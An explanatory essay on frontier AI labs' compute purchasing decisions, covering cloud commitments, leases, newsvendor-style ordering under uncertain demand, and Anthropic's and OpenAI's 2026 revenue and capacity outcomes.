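# Should a Frontier AI Lab Cut Its Compute Spending? The Cost of Racing and the Cost of Not Learning from Use

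## What a frontier lab buys, and what a cut could mean

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developing and running these models takes compute, which here means chips, data centres and electricity, and the lab has to order most of it long before using it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the delay at a year or two in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). A lab that decides at the end of 2026 is choosing its capacity for 2028 or so. Signing now commits it to pay even if the customers do not come, while keeping the cash risks leaving it with too few chips to serve its customers or to train a model as good as its rivals'.

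The lab has little evidence on which to base a revenue forecast. It knows its present revenue, which the industry usually quotes as a run rate, meaning recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at $13 billion in August 2025 and at more than $40 billion a year later. When revenue triples in a year, a forecast that is one year early or late is off by a factor of three, and Amodei argues that an overestimate of that kind can bankrupt a lab.

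### Three uses of the same chips

Serving customers takes inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Capability research takes compute for experiments and for training stronger models. Training produces a model from data, and labs now add a phase of reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. Safety research takes compute for work that makes models less likely to cause harm. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a lab should divide its compute among these uses, starting from 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety.

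A chip running an experiment can't serve customers at the same time, but a lab can move much of its capacity from one use to the other. Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic also said that demand had historically exceeded available capacity. When that happens, research uses chips that customers would have paid to use.

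Anthropic spends a smaller share of its compute budget on paying customers than in Gan's starting point. He calculates from the company's accounts that they took at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, the company's own use of its models and free users, which the accounts do not separate. For OpenAI, Gan cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that research and development took about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic estimated that safety work used only about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), though Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels.

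Amodei told Patel that a lab cannot keep putting all its compute into training, because it would earn nothing and so could not raise money or buy the next year's chips. Nor can it only serve its current model, because it would fall behind and lose its customers. He also said that a lab chooses its total compute, but demand then determines how that compute is divided. Research gets fewer chips when demand is higher than expected and more when it is lower. Anthropic's accounts fit this poorly. If customers want more than the company can serve, and serving paying customers still takes little more than a quarter of its compute spending, then the company is holding chips back for research. Gan reads the filing the same way. The lab therefore decides the division at least partly itself, and it can cut one use without cutting the others.

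### How a lab buys capacity

A compute commitment is a contract that obliges a lab to pay for future capacity whether or not it needs it. Many cloud contracts, in which a company such as Amazon or Google owns the data centre and sells the use of it, are of this kind. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums in Anthropic's amended filing as $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. Anthropic owes these sums regardless of use but pays only as each supplier delivers, so if a data centre is late, the payment is delayed too. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that contracts run for one to 20 years. Some of the capacity will not start until between 2028 and 2031, well beyond the year or two that Amodei mentioned.

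Other contracts are easier to end. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic with compute from its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). A lab with such a contract can cut its spending quickly, but it can also lose the compute quickly if its supplier withdraws. SpaceX trains its own Grok models at one of the same sites.

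Under a lease, the lab rents particular equipment or premises for a fixed term. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year. Even Anthropic Direct, which Forlini describes as the company setting up its own data centres, relies on leases. Partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic pays them $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. Some power agreements last 20 years while the chip leases last five, so the lab may still owe money for electricity after it returns the chips.

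Suppliers want firm commitments because they have to finance construction, and their lenders rely on the tenant's promise to pay. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, so a lab in that position would be buying less by choice.

A company can also own its data centres, as SpaceX and Google do. It then pays for construction and cannot hand the building back, but it can rent out what it does not need. A company that leases has fewer options for dealing with capacity it no longer needs. Anthropic warned investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

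In November 2026 Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, came to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The company was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Although payments due and recorded expenses are not quite the same, the gap is wide enough to show that existing contracts already commit the company to a large increase. A cut decided at the end of 2026 would do little to reduce spending in 2027 and would mostly affect later years. By contrast, many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear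 it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

### What a gigawatt costs, and how fast the industry grows

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt of compute at $10–15 billion a year. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, concluded from a conference call by the chip designer Broadcom that Anthropic's demand would reach 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028. At Amodei's prices, 5 gigawatts would cost $50–75 billion a year and 10 would cost $100–150 billion.

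Amodei, who said he was doing the sums in his head, estimated that the whole industry was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure was roughly tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Epoch AI's figures suggest slower growth. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because newer chips do more work per watt, the electricity they need should grow more slowly than that.

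Even at the lower rate, with total sales growing 2.5-fold, a lab that buys as much new computing power this year as last year sees its share of new capacity fall to 40 percent of what it was. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so a third lab could double its own and still lose ground to both. In most cases, then, "cutting" means growing more slowly than planned, or more slowly than rivals, while still ending the year with more chips.

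Such a cut may affect customers less than it affects researchers. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the industry's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A lab with a fixed stock of chips gets only part of that gain, since much of it may come from newer hardware.

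### Four decisions that people call a cut

Advice to cut compute can refer to any of four decisions, which differ in what they save and how they affect usage data. A deployed model is one that people outside the research team are using, and usage data are the records of what those people ask it, what it does, and how they react. Learning from usage means using what deployment reveals to improve a model or better understand its faults.

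| Decision | What it saves or frees | Effect on usage data |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to less total compute | Cash, mostly from a year or two later | Continues, but shrinks if the lab has to ration users |
| Move compute from research to customers | No cash directly; brings in revenue if customers are waiting | Continues and probably grows |
| Release no product | Chips for inference, and the cost of running a business | Stops, except for use inside the lab |
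| Slow the training of stronger models | Chips for capability research | Continues, from models already released |

Only a smaller commitment lowers the bill by itself. The other decisions free chips that the lab keeps paying for until the contracts end, unless it can cancel the contracts or rent the chips out. A lab that makes a smaller commitment still has to decide whether customers or researchers will get less computing power.

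If it moves chips from research to customers, research slows, though by less than the loss of chips might suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Researchers, human or AI, come up with ideas and use compute to test them. With the same labour and half the compute, progress continues at 0.5^0.45, or about 73 percent, of its former pace. Gan assumes an exponent of one half, which gives 71 percent. In his scenario, a lab at full speed takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms the top human experts. If the lab halves the share of its compute that goes to research, it gets there 4.1 months later. The delay is that short because the lab's total compute keeps growing. Neither exponent has been measured,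 and if progress were proportional to compute, halving compute would halve the pace of progress.

By contrast, a lab that releases no product can give nearly all its chips to research, but investors have to pay for them, and the lab can't see how people outside it use its models. Its safety research may suffer too. Gan assumes that half of what a lab ordinarily learns about safety requires no dedicated compute, and his example is what the lab learns by studying its deployed models.

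Pacing means deliberately slowing the training of stronger models, alone or by agreement. OpenAI's 2026 training pause is an example. A lab that does this can give the freed chips to safety research or to customers, or leave them idle, and people keep using the models already released. A lab can instead hold back a finished model. Anthropic says it has delayed releases, and at first limited who could use some models, so that safety measures could keep up. Such a delay postpones usage data from the newest model, but research inside the lab can continue.

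A lab can therefore cut research while still serving all its users, or continue its research without serving any. It can also spend less overall, do less research and become a follower, deliberately staying some months behind the frontier and reaching each level of capability at lower cost. Any of these cuts is unilateral if the lab's rivals carry on as before.

### Who argues for what

In early 2026, Amodei wanted to limit Anthropic's commitments. The company would buy enough compute for strong growth, but not for the tenfold yearly growth it had seen until then, and he thought it was spending somewhat less than some rivals. OpenAI committed to more. In September, Parekh (2026), in his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, compared OpenAI's $750 billion with Anthropic's $517 billion. The difference is now less clear because Anthropic's November filing gives $900.9 billion, which is more than either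 figure, although the counts may not cover the same things.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped found Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to do research without first selling a product. Others want the labs to slow down together. Amodei called for this in September 2026, and a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed rules that would reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic wrote that it would expect its figures, including how it divides its compute, to change if the industry coordinated on pacing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other labs do, but will otherwise pace the frontier only if the rest of the industry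 does too.

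## How much compute to commit to when demand is uncertain

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. In early 2026 the company had to decide how much compute it would want at the end of 2027. If the trend held, its revenue run rate would be $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Amodei told Patel that part of him wondered whether growth would continue at that rate, but he could not buy compute on the assumption that it would.

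### The argument for ordering less than the trend implies

Suppose a lab expects its revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and orders $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Amodei counted this as a $5 trillion order, because the lab would be paying for five years. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, there would be "no hedge on earth" against bankruptcy. He expected the same outcome if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if it arrived a year late.

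The $800 billion example is the least convincing of these, because investors might well lend $200 billion to a lab that had multiplied its revenue by 80 in two years. The other errors would leave much larger gaps. A lab facing a $1 trillion bill would have only $100 billion of revenue after a year's delay, or $250 billion with fivefold growth, and it is hard to see who would cover the difference in either case.

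The smaller amount that Amodei chose would support revenue in the hundreds of billions. He accepted that Anthropic might have to turn customers away, and that even this order might be too large. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he had described the same "real dilemma" at a conference in December 2025.

Forecasts are this unreliable because small differences in growth compound. Growth of 9.6 percent a month triples revenue in a year, 14.4 percent multiplies it by five, and 21.2 percent by ten. After two years, a company growing at the fastest of these rates has 11 times the revenue of one growing at the slowest, with the same starting revenue. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, calls the spread of outcomes a "cone of uncertainty" in an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*.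 Rao said that Anthropic picks several points in the cone, one to two years ahead, and works backwards to the compute each would need. He also said it wants to aim towards the top of the range. He sounds bolder than Amodei did, but the top of his range may be well below tenfold growth.

### What a lab earns when its forecast is right

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of a lab that predicts demand correctly. The lab spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half to train models. Serving customers brings in $150 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $50 billion. The numbers are illustrative and leave out salaries and all other costs besides compute.

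In these accounts, if revenue falls to $100 billion, a third below plan, the spare chips go to research and the lab makes no profit that year. If customers want $225 billion of service, serving them uses $75 billion of the compute. The lab then makes a profit of $125 billion but has half the research compute it planned for. Amodei concluded that a lab makes a profit when it has underestimated demand and a loss when it has overestimated it.

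He also followed a single model through its life. Training it cost $1 billion last year. This year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so over its life it earns $2 billion. But the company also spends $10 billion this year on training the next model, which brings its spending to $11 billion and leaves it with a $7 billion loss. A company can keep losing money even if every model is profitable, as long as each training run costs far more than the last. Amodei expects training costs to level off eventually, because the economy can't keep supporting such increases. Until then, a lab has no profits to cover the losses from a bad forecast, and it depends most on investors in the years when it makes its largest commitments.

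### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this kind of decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. Unsold papers are worthless the next day. Compute is similar, since nobody can store an unused hour of chip time.

Let Q be the capacity that a lab orders, c the cost of one unit, and p the revenue that the unit brings in if a customer uses it. Write F(Q) for the probability that demand turns out to be Q or less. One more unit costs c whatever happens. It brings in p only if demand is greater than Q, which has a probability of 1 − F(Q). The lab gains by ordering more as long as p × (1 − F(Q)) is greater than c, and it should stop where the two are equal:

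F(Q) = (p − c) / p

The right-hand side is the percentile of demand that the lab should be ready to serve. In Amodei's accounts, a dollar of inference brings in three dollars, so p is 3, c is 1, and the answer is the 67th percentile. The lab should order enough compute to have a two-in-three chance of serving every customer. This is more than its median forecast calls for, because each dollar of idle compute loses $1, while each dollar of compute it lacks forgoes $2 in profit. Anthropic's actual margin was wider. Kahn reports revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and a cost of $2.4 billion for serving customers, which would put the answer at the 85th percentile.

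These figures exclude research, on the assumption that the lab would spend that money anyway. If every dollar of inference comes with a dollar of research, as in Amodei's accounts, then $3 of revenue costs $2 of compute. The same formula then gives (3 − 2)/3, or the 33rd percentile, so the lab should order less than its median forecast. A lab that wants research to grow in step with its business should be much more cautious than its margin on inference suggests. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in a little over $2 for every dollar it spent on compute of all kinds, which gives a percentile just above the 50th.

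The rule also assumes that the price stays the same whether demand is strong or weak. But a lab with idle chips would probably cut its prices, and so would its rivals, which lowers p just when the lab has bought too much. Amodei expects margins to hold up because he thinks only three or four companies will supply frontier models, and their models will be good at different things. Patel replied that a lab's margin depends on how good the next-best model is, so the lab has to keep improving its own model to keep its margin.

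### When a loss can end the company

A lab with $50 billion in cash can survive a $10 billion loss, but a $200 billion loss would end the business, along with all the profit it might have made later. The simple rule doesn't account for this, because it counts the larger loss as exactly 20 times as bad as the smaller one.

To include this, let W be the cash that the lab can afford to lose and V the value of its future business if it survives. It fails when its revenue falls short of its compute bill by more than W. That happens when demand is below

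D* = (cQ − W) / p

Each extra unit the lab orders raises this threshold by c/p, and so makes failure more likely. If the lab subtracts the expected loss of V from its expected profit and again finds the best order, the rule becomes

F(Q) = (p − c)/p − V × f(D*) × c/p²

where f(D*) measures how likely demand is to land close to the threshold. The last term can only lower the answer. It is large when the lab has a valuable future to lose and a real chance of ending up near the threshold. It is zero when W covers the whole order, because the lab could then pay its bill without a single customer.

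Ordinary caution usually favors a smaller order too. *On stochastic auctions in risk-averse electricity markets with uncertain supply* (2018) treats a power generator as a newsvendor who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and shows that such a seller picks an equal or lower percentile than a risk-neutral one. But *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025) finds that when ordering is cheap and the seller doesn't know the full distribution of demand, a more cautious seller may rationally order more. A lab earning three dollars of revenue per dollar of inference might be close to that case, so the argument for a smaller order rests mainly on the risk of insolvency.

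Limited liability, however, encourages larger orders. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, and suppliers and lenders bear the rest. Owners of a lab with little cash and doubtful prospects (a small V in the formula) may therefore prefer a very large order, since they keep the gains if demand arrives and others take most of the loss if it doesn't.

### A worked example

The table below applies Amodei's accounts to three growth rates. Revenue starts at $10 billion, and customer demand grows three-, five- or tenfold a year for two years. Half the compute serves customers and earns $3 of revenue per $1 spent, and the other half is used for research. Each result is one year's revenue minus one year's compute spending, in billions of dollars.

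| Yearly commitment | Most revenue it can serve | Demand of $90bn (3× a year) | Demand of $250bn (5× a year) | Demand of $1,000bn (10× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $150bn | −10 | +50 | +50 |
| $300bn | $450bn | −210 | −50 | +150 |
| $1,000bn | $1,500bn | −910 | −750 | 0 |

The $1 trillion commitment does worse than the $300 billion one at every growth rate. Even if demand grows tenfold a year, a third of the capacity set aside for customers sits unused. An order of about $667 billion would be enough to serve $1 trillion of demand.

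The real choice is between committing $100 billion and committing $300 billion. If the three growth rates are equally likely, the smaller commitment makes $30 billion on average and the larger one loses about $37 billion. The larger commitment does better on average only if the probability of tenfold growth is greater than the probability of fivefold growth plus twice the probability of threefold growth. Tenfold growth must therefore have a chance of more than 50 percent if the lab rules out threefold growth, or more than 60 percent if it thinks threefold and fivefold growth are equally likely.

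Plans of roughly these sizes were under discussion in early 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* put Anthropic's reported plans at 10 gigawatts or more over the next few years, and the partnerships OpenAI announced in 2025 at more than 30 gigawatts. At Amodei's price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, Anthropic's plans would cost $100–150 billion a year and OpenAI's $300–450 billion once all the capacity was running. Much about OpenAI's deals was unclear, including whether they were all firm orders.

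The table assumes that half of the compute always goes to research. If the lab can move those chips to serving customers, a $100 billion commitment can bring in up to $300 billion, and profit at fivefold growth rises from $50 billion to $150 billion, but little compute would be left for research. Rao said that Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models even when this makes it harder to serve customers.

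### The cost of turning customers away

A lab that commits $100 billion and then faces demand of $1 trillion has to refuse $850 billion of sales. The table shows a profit of $50 billion, but the lab would have made $333 billion if it had ordered the right amount. That $283 billion shortfall is larger than the $210 billion a lab loses if it commits $300 billion and gets threefold growth. Someone who minds a missed gain as much as a loss would find the $300 billion commitment attractive. The case for the smaller commitment depends on what each lab can do afterward, since the lab that ordered too little is still profitable and can order more.

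A refused sale can also cost more than the sale itself, because the customer may not come back. Tech Brew (2026) reported in April that outages at Anthropic had pushed some business customers to competitors. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the same danger for AI companies in general: too little compute makes the service slower or less reliable, and users leave. If g is the later profit that leaves with a refused customer, the rule becomes

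F(Q) = (p − c + g) / (p + g)

With p at 3 and c at 1, setting g to 3 raises the best compute commitment from the 67th percentile of demand to the 83rd. Later sections cover what else a lab loses when customers leave, including the data they would have provided.

A shortage costs less if the lab can buy more capacity late. Suppose it can always buy compute for $1.50 that would have cost $1 in advance. A lab that orders too little then loses 50 cents per unit instead of a $2 margin, and the best order falls to (1.5 − 1)/1.5, or the 33rd percentile of demand. This assumption fails when everyone is short of compute. Record spending of nearly $700 billion by the largest data centre owners in 2026 still did not buy enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A lab in that position can limit usage, delay new customers, or look for scarcer and probably more expensive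 capacity, according to an interview in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought Anthropic needed well over 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and would find it very hard to get them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, weighed the same risks in November 2025 and reached the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He wrote that a shortage of compute was both "more significant and more likely" for OpenAI than a surplus, according to CIOL, an Indian technology news site. This combines a forecast of demand with a judgment about which mistake would do more harm. As evidence, he pointed to products that OpenAI and its competitors already had to limit or delay, and he projected that OpenAI's revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, Malay Mail (2025) reported. A shortage today shows that earlier orders were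 too small. It is weaker evidence of whether demand in two years will justify an order many times larger, and no evidence of whether the company could survive being wrong.

### What cash reserves change

A lab's cash reserves determine which of the losses in the table it can survive. With $10 billion in reserve, a lab that commits $300 billion goes bankrupt at both threefold and fivefold growth. With $100 billion it survives fivefold growth, and with $250 billion it also survives threefold growth, at least for the first year.

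The contracts last longer than a year, so the reserve has to last until demand catches up. At threefold growth, demand reaches $270 billion in the following year. The lab then loses another $30 billion on its $300 billion commitment before it starts to make money, so it needs a reserve of $240 billion in all. At fivefold growth it needs only $50 billion, because demand passes $1 trillion in that following year. If growth stops altogether, no reserve of this kind is enough.

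The same commitment is more dangerous for an independent lab than for a large technology company, which has other profitable businesses that can pay for a mistake. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet, and as much as $135 billion at Meta. Amodei argued that Anthropic has some protection of its own because it has better margins and sells mostly to businesses, whose spending he considers steadier than consumers'.

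### Should someone who expects transformative AI buy far more?

Dwarkesh Patel found Amodei's caution hard to reconcile with his forecasts. Amodei thought that AI would probably become a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years, meaning a very large number of copies of a model as capable as Nobel Prize winners. Employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so such a system ought to be worth trillions, and Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of compute to run it. If existing companies were slow to use it, the AIs could start their own companies or work on improving AI. It seemed to Patel that Anthropic was buying compute as if this were ten years away.

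Amodei's main reply was that revenue will come later than the technology. He could be wrong by a year or two about when the models arrive, and by another year or two, perhaps five, about when trillions of dollars in revenue follow. A model might find a cure for a disease, but someone still has to develop the drug, manufacture it and get it approved. The Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Even Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which is very easy for a developer to set up, reaches individual programmers and start-ups many months before it reaches large companies with legal and security checks.

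This is a good answer for existing customers, but a less complete one for AIs that start their own companies, since they wouldn't have to wait for a cautious employer to adopt them. Amodei's point about drug approval still applies to them, and Patel himself allowed a year for clinical trials. Using the AIs for research may make the next model much better, but it brings in no money in the year when the compute bill is due.

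Amodei also argued that extra research compute brings diminishing returns. He thinks a model's capability rises with the logarithm of the compute that goes into it, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If the lab in his accounts raised research from 50 to 70 percent of its compute, it would spend another $20 billion to make its training 1.4 times as large, for about half the gain of a doubling. He thinks the lab might do better to spend the money on serving customers or hiring engineers.

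Patel replied that even diminishing returns could be high when the product is a genius, and that $1 trillion of compute is worth much more than $300 billion if a competitor is buying a trillion. Amodei granted that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Amodei's argument about logarithms concerns capability, and revenue need not follow the same curve. If most customers want whichever model is best, a small lead could bring in a lot of money. Rao takes a similar view, saying that the returns to having the most capable model are extremely high, especially among business customers. The delay in revenue is therefore a stronger argument for a small order than the logarithm is.

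Supply also limits how much compute a lab can buy. Amodei said that nobody could buy $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 because that much would not exist. He estimated that the whole industry will be spending trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. He and Patel therefore expect similar totals, and the remaining question is how much of that one lab should buy. In a later interview, Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. A lab could buy a larger share only by outbidding other buyers.

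The strength of the objection depends on how much cash the lab has. Suppose a lab is certain that its revenue will grow tenfold a year, but the growth comes a year late. Demand is $100 billion in the first year of a five-year contract and at least $1 trillion in each year after that. Under the assumptions of the table, a commitment of $300 billion a year loses $200 billion in the first year and then makes $150 billion a year, for a total gain of $400 billion. A commitment of $100 billion a year breaks even in the first year and makes $200 billion in total. Patel is right that a confident lab should prefer the larger order, if it has $200 billion to cover the first year's loss. A lab with $50 billion would go bankrupt, even though it was right about the technology and its revenue forecast was off by only a year.

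A lab can also order in stages. It didn't have to decide in early 2026 how much compute it would have in 2029, because it could order more in 2027 after seeing how revenue developed. Waiting does little harm while suppliers still have capacity to sell, but a lot if rivals have already reserved it. The case for ordering a lot early therefore depends partly on a forecast that compute will stay scarce.

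### Ways to soften the commitment

The newsvendor rule shows what a softer contract is worth. In *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023), the seller recovers a salvage value s on each unsold item, so ordering one too many costs only c − s. The best order then satisfies

F(Q) = (p − c) / (p − s)

If a lab can rent out unused inference capacity for half of what it pays, s is 0.5, and the best commitment rises from the 67th percentile of demand to the 80th. If every dollar of inference comes with a dollar of research and the lab can rent out both at half price, the best commitment rises from the 33rd percentile to the 50th.

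But s probably falls when a lab has spare capacity, because that happens when demand for AI has disappointed, and other labs are then likely to have spare capacity too. According to the consultancy BCG, buyers and sellers mostly agree prices in private and list prices rarely match them, so the lab may not know what its chips would fetch. A lab that rents its compute also needs the owner's permission to let someone else use it, unless its contract already allows this.

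Moving idle chips to research makes a surplus less wasteful, but it doesn't help the lab stay solvent, because research brings in no cash until it leads to a product.

An exit clause lets the lab stop paying. Suppose half of a $300 billion commitment has a notice period of 90 days, and demand is $90 billion. If the lab gives notice at the start of the year, it pays $150 billion on the firm half and about $37 billion on the other, so it loses about $97 billion instead of $210 billion. Suppliers want something in return, such as a higher price or the same right to leave, which SpaceX has. A supplier is most likely to leave when compute is scarce and someone else will pay more, so a mutual clause limits the cost of a surplus but makes a shortage more likely. Having several suppliers reduces that risk. PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors, thought Anthropic's share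 price would suffer unless the company showed a credible plan for using several after 2029.

With partner financing, somebody else pays for the equipment first. Hutcheson describes a deal for about $35 billion of Google's AI chips, in which a company created for the purpose borrows from investment funds and banks, buys the chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the lenders. They release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt grows roughly in line with the number of chips they could seize. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, has promised to cover most lenders' losses, up to $29 billion, if Anthropic stops paying.

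Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom supports, and 8.5 percent on a smaller part that it doesn't. Hutcheson notes that the supported lenders are also repaid first, so Broadcom's support accounts for at most 2.75 percentage points of interest, or up to $660 million a year on the $24 billion involved. Under this arrangement, the lab doesn't have to raise the purchase price, and its partner bears part of the loss from a default. But the lab still owes the rent, and cheaper finance may lead it to commit to more compute.

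Equity is safer, because a company that has sold shares doesn't have to repay the money. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. That would cover more than two years of the $50 billion annual loss the table shows for a $300 billion commitment with fivefold growth, but less than one year of the loss with threefold growth. A lab has to raise such money while investors are still confident, since a disappointing forecast would frighten them too. The drawback is that existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company, even if it never needs the cash.

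A lab can also ask its customers to share the risk. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses lower prices if they sign multiyear contracts with a minimum payment they cannot cancel. These contracts narrow the range of possible revenue, while the other measures only reduce the cost of a bad outcome. By June 2026 the contracts amounted to about $10.8 billion in future revenue, roughly a tenth of one year's payments under the smallest commitment in the table.

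## What happened to Anthropic and OpenAI after their compute decisions

In early 2026 Anthropic was ordering less compute than its growth implied, while OpenAI was planning for much more. Their results for the rest of the year allow a first comparison, as long as quarterly revenue, run rates, commitments and cash burn (the amount by which a lab's spending exceeds the cash it takes in) are kept separate.

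At a fast-growing company, the run rate is far above the revenue of the past 12 months. Amodei's figure of $9–10 billion for 2025 must be a year-end run rate, because Parekh puts Anthropic's full-year 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion.

### How far Anthropic's growth departed from its plan

At the December 2025 conference where he described his dilemma, Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, EconoTimes reports. The company wants to be able to pay its bills even in that scenario. It can order more compute than demand in that scenario would justify only if it has cash to cover the difference, and it had little cash at the time. Of the $141.1 billion it had raised by October 2026, $110.8 billion arrived in the first half of 2026, which leaves about $30 billion from all earlier years.

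The table shows what happened next. The revenue figures come from Parekh; Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*; and Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some quarterly figures were calculated by subtraction. The last column shows the factor by which revenue would grow in a year at that quarter's growth rate.

| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Same pace for a year |
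|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.4bn | 76% | 10× |
| Q4 2025 | $2.1bn | 49% | 5× |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7bn | 130% | 28× |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6bn | 144% | 36× |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0bn | 47% | 5× |

When Amodei explained his caution to Patel, Anthropic's revenue had grown at a fivefold annual pace in the latest full quarter. Growth then accelerated far beyond the tenfold yearly trend he had declined to bet on. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its revenue run rate as $47 billion in May 2026. Tenfold yearly growth from the end of 2025 would have brought it to about $25 billion by then.

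Anthropic ran short of compute. Tech Brew reported in April that outages had pushed some business customers to competitors. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it lost. In the first half of the year, it earned $16.3 billion from paying customers and spent $2.4 billion serving them, or almost $7 of revenue for each dollar spent. If it was short another $500 million of serving capacity, and the extra customers would have paid at the same rate as existing ones, it lost about $3.4 billion in revenue.

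The shortage was partly Anthropic's choice. By Gan's calculation, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in that half-year, which puts the total at about $9 billion or more. The missing $500 million would have been less than 6 percent of that, and Anthropic could have taken it from research but preferred to protect research, as Rao said it would.

The shortage also made Anthropic's accounts look good. In the first quarter of 2025, the company spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents and made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters that its S-1 covers. This fits Amodei's argument that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand.

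### Buying compute in a hurry

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Amazon in turn invested $5 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, for a total of up to a quarter of the minimum purchase. That month Anthropic also arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, which Broadcom helps to design and will supply from 2027 to 2031.

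Chips arriving in 2027 could not serve customers in the spring of 2026, so Anthropic turned to SpaceX, which sells the competing Grok models and already had data centres running. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that capacity was to grow during May and June at a reduced fee, before the full $1.25 billion a month applied. Anthropic got capacity in weeks that normally takes a year or two to arrange. By October it had signed deals with SpaceX, including this first one, for up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, according to Forlini.

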